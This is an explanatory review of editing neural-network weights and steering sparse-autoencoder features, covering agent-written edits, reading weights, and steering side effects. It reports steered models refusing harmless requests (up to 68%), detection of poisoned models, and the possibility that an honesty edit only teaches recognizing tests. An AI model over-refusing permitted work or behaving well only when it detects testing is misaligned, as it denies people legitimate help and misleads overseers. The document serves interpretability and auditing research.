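Syed also trained an edit of similar or smaller size with gradient descent. He had Qwen answer practice problems with thinking switched off, kept the correct answers, and rewrote them as short pieces of reasoning that end properly. He then trained only the weights with the largest gradients on these examples. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0%. Training took two to nine minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough, although generating the full set had taken almost an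 hour of GPU time.

Many of the weights that Syed's training changed can act together as an added constant. Qwen has no constants of its own in these layers, but some of its activations hardly vary from token to token. If such an activation has an average of $\mu$ and training changes its outgoing weights by $\Delta$, the layer's output shifts by about $\mu\Delta$ on every token. To check this, Syed trained an edit that changed only four columns of weights in the first three layers, then replaced it with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model's activations. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the vectors and 42.7% with the edit, though it finished more answers with the edit. The four-column edit was therefore, in effect, steering, but Syed didn't test whether the other weights in his edits work the same way. Those weights matter too, since in the edit of 1,398 weights the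 model scored higher with only the 510 changes outside these columns (about 33%) than with only the 888 inside them (about 25%).

Kundu gave Opus 5.5 the same task as Astra, and it found a third solution at the model's output. It changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking, and scaled down all of the model's scores for the next token. Scaling down the scores makes the choice of token more random, which helps a model leave a loop. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the first 88% of the time, but only 73% of the time if the scores are halved. On its own, the scaling raised the model's score from 6.7% to about 21%, which Kundu counts as roughly a third of the gain.

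| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Where it acts | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | Layers 15 and 19 | 48.1%, or 52.1% in Syed's rerun |
| Opus 5.5's edit | The output | 58.1% |
| Syed's trained edit of 1,398 weights | Mostly the first three layers | 45.7% |
| Thinking mode off | No weights changed | 41.0% |

The scoring rules and settings differ between the rows, so small gaps in score mean little. Astra's edit seems to do more than stop the loops early. It scored higher than Syed's with the full token limit but lower at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, because it lets the model reason for longer. Adding Syed's larger edit at half strength to Astra's brought the score to 62.2%.

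The small share of weights that Astra changed is weaker evidence of precision than it appears. The score hardly moved when Syed trained 1,398 weights in random positions, but it rose to 43.4% when he trained 139,750, also in random positions and about as many as Astra had changed. An edit of that size can apparently fix the loops from almost anywhere in the model if gradient descent sets the values.

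### Reading weights without running the model

An auditor would be more interested in the other half of the claim, that a language model can identify what a network does from its weights. Astra's failure with the sycophantic model suggests a limit, but Kundu got the opposite result with Opus 5.5, which picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts on three pairs he had trained himself. The chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 64. Opus 5.5 had the models' vocabulary and word vectors, and had been told which fault to look for and that one of the two models had it.

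Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tried to find out how such readings work. He trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and gave them to Opus 5.5 as text, without tools or class names. The model was good at local calculations. For example, it worked out from statistics stored with the weights that one network had stopped training after about three updates.

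Opus 5.5 was much worse at working out what the network's outputs meant. The ten classes in CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset, always come in the same order, with vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 still noticed that these four outputs belonged together, but it interpreted them using the usual order, so every pair of classes it named was wrong. It also described a classifier of satellite images, which was 99.57% accurate, as a classifier of animal photos. One output it called "frog" depended on a feature that responds most strongly to trees.

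Ahmed concludes that Opus 5.5 combines arithmetic at the network's edges with expectations about familiar datasets, and doesn't trace the computation in between. He tested only Opus 5.5, mostly with single runs, but Kundu saw the same pattern in small text models trained on Python, English or Japanese in Roman letters. Opus 5.5 said the training text was English in all 15 runs, though when asked which attention heads copy earlier text, it always included the correct one.

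Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, found that Astra and Opus 5.5 could each name the game a network plays in all 12 cases, but did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights, so the models do use the weights. However, Takehi had told the models in the prompts what each input represents, and the first layer of such a network is laid out like the game board. On three new games, Astra identified where objects were on the board but mostly failed to work out the rules.

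In the test closest to an audit, the same team had Astra read weights as text. Astra picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, and a malicious add-on in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. This could still serve as a cheap first screen, with a person or another method investigating whatever it flags.

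Size is another obstacle. The tractor paper cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Even the models that Takehi's team repaired are thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, who proposed the Oxford agenda on correcting models, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably developed its abilities only because its training covered similar experiments that people had already done.

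### Comparisons with fine-tuning

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, measure these abilities on 42 tasks, which include reading, repairing and writing weights. Their scoring formula is

$$S = G \cdot e^{-2.23D} \cdot (1 - 0.1u) \cdot (1 - 0.1c)$$

$G$ is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, $D$ is the loss on a general benchmark, and $u$ and $c$ are the shares of the editing and computing budgets that it uses. If an edit achieves 80% of the possible improvement, lowers the benchmark score by 10 percentage points, and uses half the editing budget and all the computing budget, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.55. The penalty for damage is mild, since an edit that achieves the full improvement but loses 10 points on the benchmark still scores at least 0.65.

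Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74 at reading networks and 0.83 at writing them from scratch, but only 0.40 at repairing them. No system's repair of a language model came close to a gradient-trained fix. These scores are lower bounds, because an automatic check for rule-breaking gave some runs a zero that nobody has reviewed.

One set of tasks tests whether a model can tell if an edit is possible. A loop like Qwen's hides an ability the model already has, which an edit can uncover, but changing a few weights won't supply knowledge the model never acquired. All three Claude models did about as well as random guessing at telling these cases apart. A developer who relied on one of them could spend a long time searching for an edit that doesn't exist.

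Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, got better results on simpler tasks. They gave four frontier models 16 examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and 50 runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The frontier models had to edit Qwen's weights so that it could do the task with no examples in its prompt. The unedited Qwen model scored almost zero. Finished edits averaged 88.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 90.4% for Opus 5.5, while four kinds of gradient training on the same examples reached between 86.5% and 88.2%.

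The editors' scores overstate their performance for two reasons. The scores exclude runs that never finished, and counting those runs lowers Opus 5.5 to 80.5%, below all four kinds of training. The editors also wrote extra examples from their own knowledge, which ordinary training can't do. When Skianis and Likas prohibited this, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.8%, still close to the trained versions, but Astra fell to 81.0%.

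Many of the edits worked like ROME's store of keys and values. The editor rewrote a nearly silent neuron's input weights to detect the prompt's format, then set its output weights to add the shift in activations that the 16 examples would have caused. When the researchers rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, the score of Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13% because the detector no longer recognized the format. A trained edit of one matrix scored 48%, and the unedited model with examples in its prompt scored 89%. Telling the editor in advance about four wordings raised the average score across them from 32% to 78%, but the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights.

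Small edits sometimes had side effects too. Gemini's edits reduced Qwen's ability to learn other tasks from examples by 13 points on average, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 weights.

In *WeightCode*, the language model writes a program that calculates the edit, and not the new weights themselves. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, describe the result as

$$W' = p(W, I)$$

where $p$ is the program, $W$ the network's weights and $I$ some knowledge about the task, such as a rule or a few examples. While it writes the program, the language model can run the network and has eight chances to check a candidate. The researchers keep the best candidate that does almost no damage to old abilities.

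One program makes an image classifier more resistant to noise. It measures how noise shifts the classifier's activations and finds neurons that are almost inactive on clean images. It rewrites six of these neurons to switch on when the activations move in the noise direction and subtract the shift. The rewritten neurons mostly stay off on clean images, so accuracy on those images hardly changes.

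Li and colleagues reran ten such programs on five other classifiers with the same design, each trained from a different random start. On average the programs kept 83% to 110% of the original gain. Copying the finished weight changes to the other classifiers achieved almost nothing, because networks that do the same job can use different neurons and directions for it. Edits based on SAE features have the same problem. A program that takes new measurements avoids it. A company that regularly releases new versions of a model might find such a program more useful than a catalogue it has to rebuild each time. But the tests covered only networks of one design at a time, none of them a large language model.

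WeightCode also beat eight kinds of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard set of photos, when each had the same labelled images and the same number of checks. Some of this advantage comes from what the language model already knows. In a test with simple commands, a program that had the grammar as a written rule changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on new commands that contain "jump" from 0% to 99.8%. Fine-tuning on the few available examples gained almost nothing, but it reached 99.6% when the researchers used the grammar to generate more training commands. The program's main advantage on this task was that it changed only about 1/594 as many weights.

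### A repair that began with a diagnosis

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) compares all three routes on one flaw in OmniLearned, a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Adding one particle with very little momentum to a jet shouldn't change its class. But adding a photon with 0.1% of the jet's momentum reduced the share of W-boson jets that the model recognized from 80% to 54%.

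They looked for the cause before trying a fix. One attention head gave the added photon 57% of its attention on average, while no other head in the main part of the network gave it more than 5%. Replacing that head's output with its output for the original jet removed 58% of the unwanted change, and two other heads accounted for most of the rest. The model had trained on several simulated datasets, one of which included weaker neutral particles than another, and it had learned to use weak particles as a sign of which dataset a jet came from. When such a particle appeared, the probability the model assigned to the correct dataset dropped from 99% to 1.5%.

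The team then tried three repairs: fine-tuning with a small set of adjustable weights, removing three SAE directions, and letting language-model agents edit the weights with at most 50 queries to the model. All three removed most of the flaw, and the improvement carried over to tasks the team hadn't used to design the repairs. The SAE and agent edits changed far fewer weights than fine-tuning. A broader version of the fine-tuning also removed most of the flaw but more than halved the model's response to real physical differences between jets.

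The agents did better when the team told them more about the flaw. Results can also vary between runs. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra three times for a network that plays the game Breakout, the networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Anyone who uses an agent for a repair should therefore run it several times and report every result, including failures.

### Whether an unexplained edit can serve an auditor

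An auditor can check whether an edit removed a fault by testing the edited model like any other, regardless of how the edit was found. But search needs a score to improve, and each of the repairs above began with a fault that a program could score automatically. Search therefore can't target a fault that nobody has noticed.

An auditor cannot assume that a successful edit reveals the cause of a fault. Qwen's loops stopped after changes in the first three layers, in layers 15 and 19, or at the output, and Syed found that his edit and Astra's pointed in almost unrelated directions. The editors could not all have found the cause. Ahmed similarly argues that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding.

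The risk is greatest for faults that a model might hide. A search for an edit that reduces lying in a set of tests could find one that makes the model more honest, or one that makes it better at recognizing tests. Either would improve the score. In Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, turning down features related to fiction and testing sometimes brought back bad behaviour, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss.

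An edit can still be explained after it is made. Syed found that the neurons Astra had changed write 40% to 56% more along the edited direction when Qwen is looping than when it finishes, which is some evidence that the direction is related to looping. Weights that a language model wrote according to a plan can be even easier to explain. Two models independently translated Astra's Breakout network into Python programs, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions that Goworek and colleagues tested. A WeightCode program is readable from the start because it specifies what to measure and which weights to change. The rest of an edited model remains as hard to read as before.

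Auditors should ask for the kind of evidence that supported the physics repair. If the flaw came from mixing datasets, a model trained on only one of them shouldn't have it. The team tested an earlier model trained on a single dataset, and weak neutral particles did not affect it.

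## Why feature edits have unintended or unreliable effects

Even when a developer edits the feature that an audit identified, the edit can change unrelated behaviour, damage the model or achieve almost nothing. Researchers have traced these failures to several causes. It helps to know the cause, because a stronger edit overcomes some and makes others worse.

### Steering to reduce social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early test of 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics. The team added each feature's direction at nine strengths between −20 and 20, then gave the steered model two tests of general knowledge, the social bias benchmark BBQ, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

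Sonnet's knowledge scores stayed fairly stable for all 29 features at edit strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. Within it, some edits had the effect that the feature's label suggests. Turning up "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" made anti-abortion answers 50 percentage points more common. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" cut the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy, although the overall bias score fell by only about 3%.

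Other edits had effects that the features' labels didn't suggest. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The pro-life feature made anti-immigration answers 21.6 points more common, while a feature for immigration itself added only 3.9 points. The pro-life feature doesn't seem to activate on texts about immigration, so the examples in its catalogue entry would not have revealed this effect.

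The measurements were noisy, with ten sampled answers per question. The team steered Sonnet both while it read the question and while it answered. In a preliminary comparison, ordinary prompting had side effects of a similar size, so part of the spillover may come from how Sonnet connects political opinions rather than from steering. Even so, a developer couldn't have predicted these results from the catalogue.

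### Overlapping directions

Later layers use a concept by taking something like a weighted sum of the activations. If $w$ is the list of weights for one concept, adding $a\,d$ to the activations $h$ changes that sum by an amount that depends on the overlap between $w$ and $d$:

$$w \cdot (h + a\,d) = w \cdot h + a\,(w \cdot d)$$

For directions of length 1, $w \cdot d$ is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If $w \cdot d$ is 0.1, a push of 50 along one direction raises the reading of the other by 5. The permanent weight edit worked through earlier had the same kind of side effect, since removing one direction changed both coordinates.

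Superposition makes some overlap between feature directions unavoidable, but most of it is slight. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so adding 50 units along one would shift the value measured along the other by less than 1. Directions for related concepts probably overlap much more, so side effects on related concepts are the main concern.

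Overlap between feature directions could explain why a feature for opposing abortion affected answers about immigration. Anthropic suggests that the underlying concepts may be correlated. But if the model has learned which opinions tend to go together, a later layer could activate one in response to the other, even if the two directions were perpendicular. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

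A developer can tell the two causes apart by measuring other features immediately after the edit, before any later layer has run. Shifts caused by overlap between features are already present at that point. They grow in proportion to the size of the edit and reverse if the edit reverses direction. Effects that appear only in later layers come from the model's own computation.

To protect a direction $e$, a developer can subtract the overlapping part from the edit and use $d' = d - (d \cdot e)\,e$. If $d$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $e$ is (1, 0), the new direction is (0, 0.8). The edit no longer changes $e$, but it moves the target only 0.64 times as far as before, so it has to be 56% stronger to have the same effect. This works for a handful of directions but not for millions. With that many, predicting side effects before an edit would be more useful than repairing the edit, and *Pre-Intervention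 Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) addresses that problem.

### Incomplete features

Ablating a feature removes only that feature's contribution to a concept. Suppose a probe gives a concept a score of 10, of which 4 comes from the feature labelled with that concept, 3 from narrower features produced by splitting and absorption, and 3 from the reconstruction error. Ablating the labelled feature leaves a score of 6, which may be enough for later layers to still use the concept.

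When this failure occurs, a probe trained on the full activations still detects the concept after the edit. Baker's method for image generators uses such a probe to determine when an edit is strong enough.

Pushing the feature below zero can hide the problem, because the edit then works on average but fails on many individual inputs. In this example, a push of −6 cancels the remaining 6, but it leaves a score of 3 on an input whose remainder is 9 and a score of −4 on one whose remainder is 2.

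Editing related features together is a better remedy. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activations best track a behaviour, though commonly chosen for steering, were not the best set to use across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about equally well, and the paper concludes that adding split features can improve the selection.

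However, the more features a developer adds because they resemble the probe's direction, the closer the combined edit comes to steering along that direction. Steering along the probe's direction needs no SAE and can also change the parts of the model's activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Activations the model never meets

Training adjusts each layer to the activations that earlier layers produce. Changing a feature's activation by a large amount creates combinations of activations that never occurred in training, and later layers may not handle them sensibly.

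Normalization makes large edits more disruptive because most layers first rescale their input to a standard size. Suppose the activations have a length of 10 and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 30. The total length is then $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2}$, or about 31.6. After rescaling, the original activations have only 32% of their usual size, and the added feature dominates the layer's input.

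Developers are often tempted to make strong edits because weak ones have no effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strong an edit to each feature must be to produce a predefined effect. In layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features did not produce that effect at any strength tested, compared with 46% in layer 36.

The clearest evidence of side effects comes from O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped the activations of candidate features to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals.

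| | No edit | Safety instruction in the prompt | Feature clamped to 10 | Feature clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Attacks over several turns that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

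The losses in mathematics and general knowledge are harder to explain than the refusals of harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question, so excessive caution doesn't explain the losses. Neither does the SAE's reconstruction error, because the team kept that error in the activations. On MMLU, the steered model became much more likely to choose answer C than any other.

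In the paper's control experiment, turning up an unrelated feature, for Western philosophy, could lower benchmark scores even more than turning up the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The paper suggests that refusal may be entangled with general ability, but a drop that also appears with an unrelated feature more likely comes from how strongly and constantly the feature is turned up. Trying an unrelated feature at the same strength is therefore an easy way to recognize this problem.

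Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

Steering without an SAE can also have unintended effects. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for models steered towards refusal with a plain difference of averages. On a general collection of text, steering raised perplexity from 12.8 to 17.6 in Gemma 2 2B and from 9.5 to 11.5 in Qwen 3 8B. Setting more than 99% of the numbers in the steering vector to zero raised it further, to 21.3 and 16.1. Changing fewer activations evidently does not by itself make an edit less disruptive.

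Newer methods reduce side effects by editing less often. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first lets the model begin its answer unedited. It then uses attribution to find the features that support the harmful continuation and sets them to zero. It adds refusal features only over the first tokens of the reply, and an optional gate limits the whole edit to prompts that look risky. Ding and colleagues report that this greatly increases refusals of disguised harmful requests while largely preserving scores on two difficult knowledge tests.

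They also found that some earlier SAE methods seemed safe only because the model's output had collapsed. A test that counts only harmful replies would rate such a model as safe.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't settle what side effects refusal steering has in stronger models. The team tested two Qwen3.5 models, which are newer than Phi-3 Mini but about as small. Both are base versions, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. The team also revised its test prompts until the larger model answered about 90% of the harmful ones, so a model with existing safety training would start with a very different refusal rate.

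### Compensation by later layers

Removing part of a model often changes its output less than the part's own contribution would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers make the token the model currently favours less likely.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, in models of several families and sizes. They found that the rest of the model compensated for the loss, usually only partly but sometimes too much, and that the amount varied a lot between prompts. They identified two mechanisms behind this compensation.

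One cause is again normalization. Suppose the final activations are (6, 8), a higher first number makes the right answer more likely, and one head contributes 3 of the 6. Normalization rescales the activations to length 1, which turns the 6 into 0.6. Ablating the head leaves (3, 8), which has a length of 8.54, so the 3 becomes 0.35. At the original scale it would have become 0.30, so normalization alone restores a sixth of the loss.

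In the other mechanism, a few neurons partly erase what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 4 to the right answer's score and these neurons respond by subtracting 1.5, the net effect is 2.5. Removing the head leaves the neurons nothing to erase, so the score drops by only 2.5, and someone who expected a drop of 4 will conclude that the model repaired 1.5 of the damage.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the term "repair", arguing that what looks like repair is a counterweight that was already operating before the ablation. It cites a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, the total push against the predicted token is typically seven times the push in its favour. The paper also treats setting a component to zero and setting it to its average as different doses of one edit, some of which fall outside the model's normal range. On this view, compensation and unnatural activations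 are partly the same problem.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) supports the idea of genuine backups. Its method removes a circuit of three attention heads and looks for the heads that take over, and it ranked a true backup above another head about 94% of the time. That figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 because they did similar damage at a similar depth. So the backups respond to the loss of one particular circuit rather than to damage in general. Both accounts could be right about different components. A developer can measure a counterweight before making an edit, but a backup may be detectable only afterwards.

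Most of this evidence concerns heads and layers, so it applies to SAE features only by analogy. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence. When Llama-3.3-70B was steered off topic, it sometimes corrected itself partway through an answer, in 3.8% of 4,877 trials. Setting 26 SAE features to zero made these corrections rarer, while ablating similar random features didn't. Zeroing the 26 features hardly changed the quality of the first attempt, so they seem to affect the correction and not the initial answer.

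At 3.8%, this is only a small obstacle to steering. Still, an edit can look effective in the opening sentences and wear off later, so developers should judge edits on complete answers. Developers can counter backups by removing them along with the original components, or by repeating the edit in later layers. Both methods change more of the model, which creates more opportunities for side effects.

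### Features that detect a concept without causing it

A feature can respond reliably to a concept but have little influence on whether the model expresses it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes how to find features that do have this influence.

They begin with the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most, calculated as in many catalogue entries. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and push the feature hard. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest and calculate

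$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the push minus $P$ without it.

One feature in layer 8 of the model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it slightly did nothing useful, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence that mentioned a character's untidy hair.

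In the two Gemma 2 models Arad and colleagues tested, few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. *Look Before You Steer* found that late features were often the hardest to steer. This apparent conflict may arise because Arad and colleagues scale each edit to the strongest feature active at that layer, so their edits grow with the activations.

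They tested the selection on AxBench, the steering benchmark on which SAEs had done poorly. Its scores combine how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions.

| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench published them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
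| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold gain over AxBench's published scores. Compared with the team's own rerun, the gain is a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The benchmark also pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding features appears to discard their concepts too. If so, the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the one used for the other methods. Choosing features by output still looks clearly better than choosing them by label, but prompting the model scores about twice as high.

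Output scores can also miss features that affect behaviour, because they measure only the effect on one word after a neutral phrase. A feature that makes a model withhold bad news from customers might hardly change the word that follows "In my experience," so a filter based on these scores would discard it. Finding such features requires steering with each candidate and measuring the behaviour itself, as OpenAI did with its 1,000 candidates for emergent misalignment.

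### When the most damaging features are the wrong ones

Another way to choose features by their effect is to ablate each one and rank them by how much worse the model then predicts text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explains how this method can fail badly, and why one of the two feature sets in its verb-agreement test never worked on GPT-2.

A handful of activations take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first in a text. Early layers produce these values, which create "attention sinks", tokens that attention heads can attend to when nothing else is relevant. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the tested models lies along a single direction. An SAE has to reproduce this direction accurately, because any error there would be huge, but it can do so in infinitely many ways.

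An SAE can reproduce the signal (8, 0) in more than one way. One feature with the direction (1, 0) does so at a strength of 8. Two features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) do so equally well at a strength of 5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so when the limit leaves room for both features, training doesn't favor the single feature over the pair. With another random seed, the SAE may learn a different pair.

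Ablating one of the pair leaves (4, −3), which halves the signal and introduces a −3 in an unrelated direction. In four models, this unrelated component alone accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage from ablating a top-ranked feature. The features therefore look extremely important, although they are accidents of training. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

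For the agreement test, Delisle and Tan took the 50 highest-ranked features of each SAE and picked the five that did most to switch the model between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, these edits did no better on GPT-2 than edits to random features. A second ranking excluded every feature with a squared overlap of at least 0.01 with the dominant direction, and edits to the features picked from it worked about 9% of the time. Both rankings used the same SAE, so it already contained the useful features, but the standard ranking had placed them further down the list.

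A success rate of 9% is still poor, and much of the shortfall seems to come from edits that were too weak. Doubling the size of the change raised the success rate from 9% to 49% on GPT-2 and from 4% to 47% on Qwen-2.5-7B, while edits based on the standard ranking stayed at or near zero. Using one feature instead of five made almost no difference. The problem also depends on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, about 65% of edits worked with either ranking.

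A careful developer might have avoided this mistake. The ranking measured damage to text in general, and someone who started with features that distinguish singular from plural subjects would probably never have looked at these features. The risk is greater for automated tools that shortlist features by ablation, and for catalogues that publish such a ranking as a measure of importance.

For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude the overlapping features, which make up fewer than 4% of the features in use. Someone training a new SAE can subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards, or penalize the strength of features as well as their number. In the example, the single feature has a total strength of 8 and the pair has 10, so a strength penalty favours the single feature. This helps explain why Paulo and Belrose found the older SAEs more stable.

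The dominant direction also inflates an SAE's reconstruction score. The team's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations, but 99.89% of that variance lay along the one direction. The SAEs missed about a third of the rest, which contains most of the content anyone would want to edit. Builders should publish the error with the dominant direction left out, since that figure shows much better how much of a concept an ablation could miss.

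## Testing an edit and deciding whether to retrain instead

Edits can fail in many ways, so a developer has to test each one before relying on it. The steps below start with the ones that take the least work, so that the developer can reject a bad edit early.

| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Predict side effects | Predicted consistency of the edit's effect, and predicted number of other features it disturbs |
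| 2. Apply the edit at several strengths | Success rate and share of broken outputs at each strength |
| 3. Test the target behaviour | Drop in the rate of the fault, minus the drop from editing a random feature |
| 4. Test reworded and indirect cases | The same drop on paraphrases, negations and longer tasks where the fault could appear |
| 5. Test related and unrelated behaviour | Share of answers that were acceptable before the edit but not after it |
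| 6. Test general capability | Change in benchmark scores, with a confidence interval |
| 7. Train the edited model further | Number of training steps until half the improvement is gone |
| 8. Combine the edit with others | Effect of the edits together, minus the sum of their separate effects |

Steps 3 to 5 need prompts that the developer hasn't used to find the feature or choose the strength. Otherwise the edit will seem to work better than it does.

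### Predicting side effects

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, a June 2026 study by Evan Duan, tests whether easily computed statistics about a feature can predict the side effects of steering with it. Duan took 300 features from each of four models, added each feature's direction at the last token of short texts, and recorded two kinds of side effect.

Stability measures whether the push does the same thing in different texts. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's logits in text $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change, then

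$$\text{stability} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)$$

The cosine is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05. To compare features fairly, Duan also divides the spread by the size of the change in the logits, because a feature can have a low spread simply by having almost no effect.

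The predictors describe how close a feature's decoder direction is to other features' directions, how often the feature activates, which features are active at the same time, and how widely its direction would change the logits if the layers between the feature and the output were skipped. A regression fitted on some of the features ranked the rest. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order was exactly right.

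| Model | Correlation for stability | Correlation for spread | Features predicted to be clean, on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | More stable, less spread |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | More stable |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Slightly less spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Less spread |

For the last column, Duan compared features that scored as clean in the regression with those that scored as messy. In Llama, the clean features disturbed 26% fewer other features for the same effect on the output. But they were no more stable, and their effects still varied greatly from text to text (average absolute cosine 0.22).

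The method transfers between models better than any particular predictor does. Crowded decoder directions were the best warning sign in GPT-2, while in Llama and Pythia the best predictor of spread was a feature's direct effect on the logits. In Gemma, the best predictor was the size of the encoder weights, which predicted stability. Even replacing Llama's SAE with one four times as large moved the benefit from predicting spread to predicting stability. A developer therefore has to steer with a few hundred features from their own model and SAE before the regression can be used to predict how the others will behave. That may be worthwhile for someone who maintains a catalogue and expects to make many edits, but for a single fault with five candidate features, testing all five is less work.

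Duan also used much smaller changes than most edits need. The main tests added one unit of a direction at one token, and in GPT-2 the advantage in spread was already weaker at two units. By comparison, *Steering LLMs?* clamps features in Gemma 2 9B to values between 100 and 575 at every token.

*Look Before You Steer* found that features with many close neighbours need weaker steering to change how often a model refuses requests. The rank correlation between crowding and the required steering strength was −0.55 in the clearest case, a layer of Gemma 2 9B. Crowding also predicted more spread in GPT-2. If both patterns hold within one model, choosing the features that are easiest to steer would also mean choosing those with the most side effects. This is only a guess, because the paper leaves side effects for later work.

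These tests are necessary even when features have good labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found no clear link between interpretability scores and steering gain (correlation −0.07, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.07).

### Choosing a strength

*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports results for several steering vectors at six strengths. These are the figures for one of them:

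| Strength | Counted as a success | Broken outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 0% |
| 4 | 34% | 0% |
| 6 | 71% | 1% |
| 8 | 84% | 32% |
| 10 | 59% | 89% |
| 12 | 23% | 100% |

Someone who looked only at the success rate would choose a strength of 8 and break a third of the outputs. At a strength of 12, every output was broken, but 23% still counted as successes.

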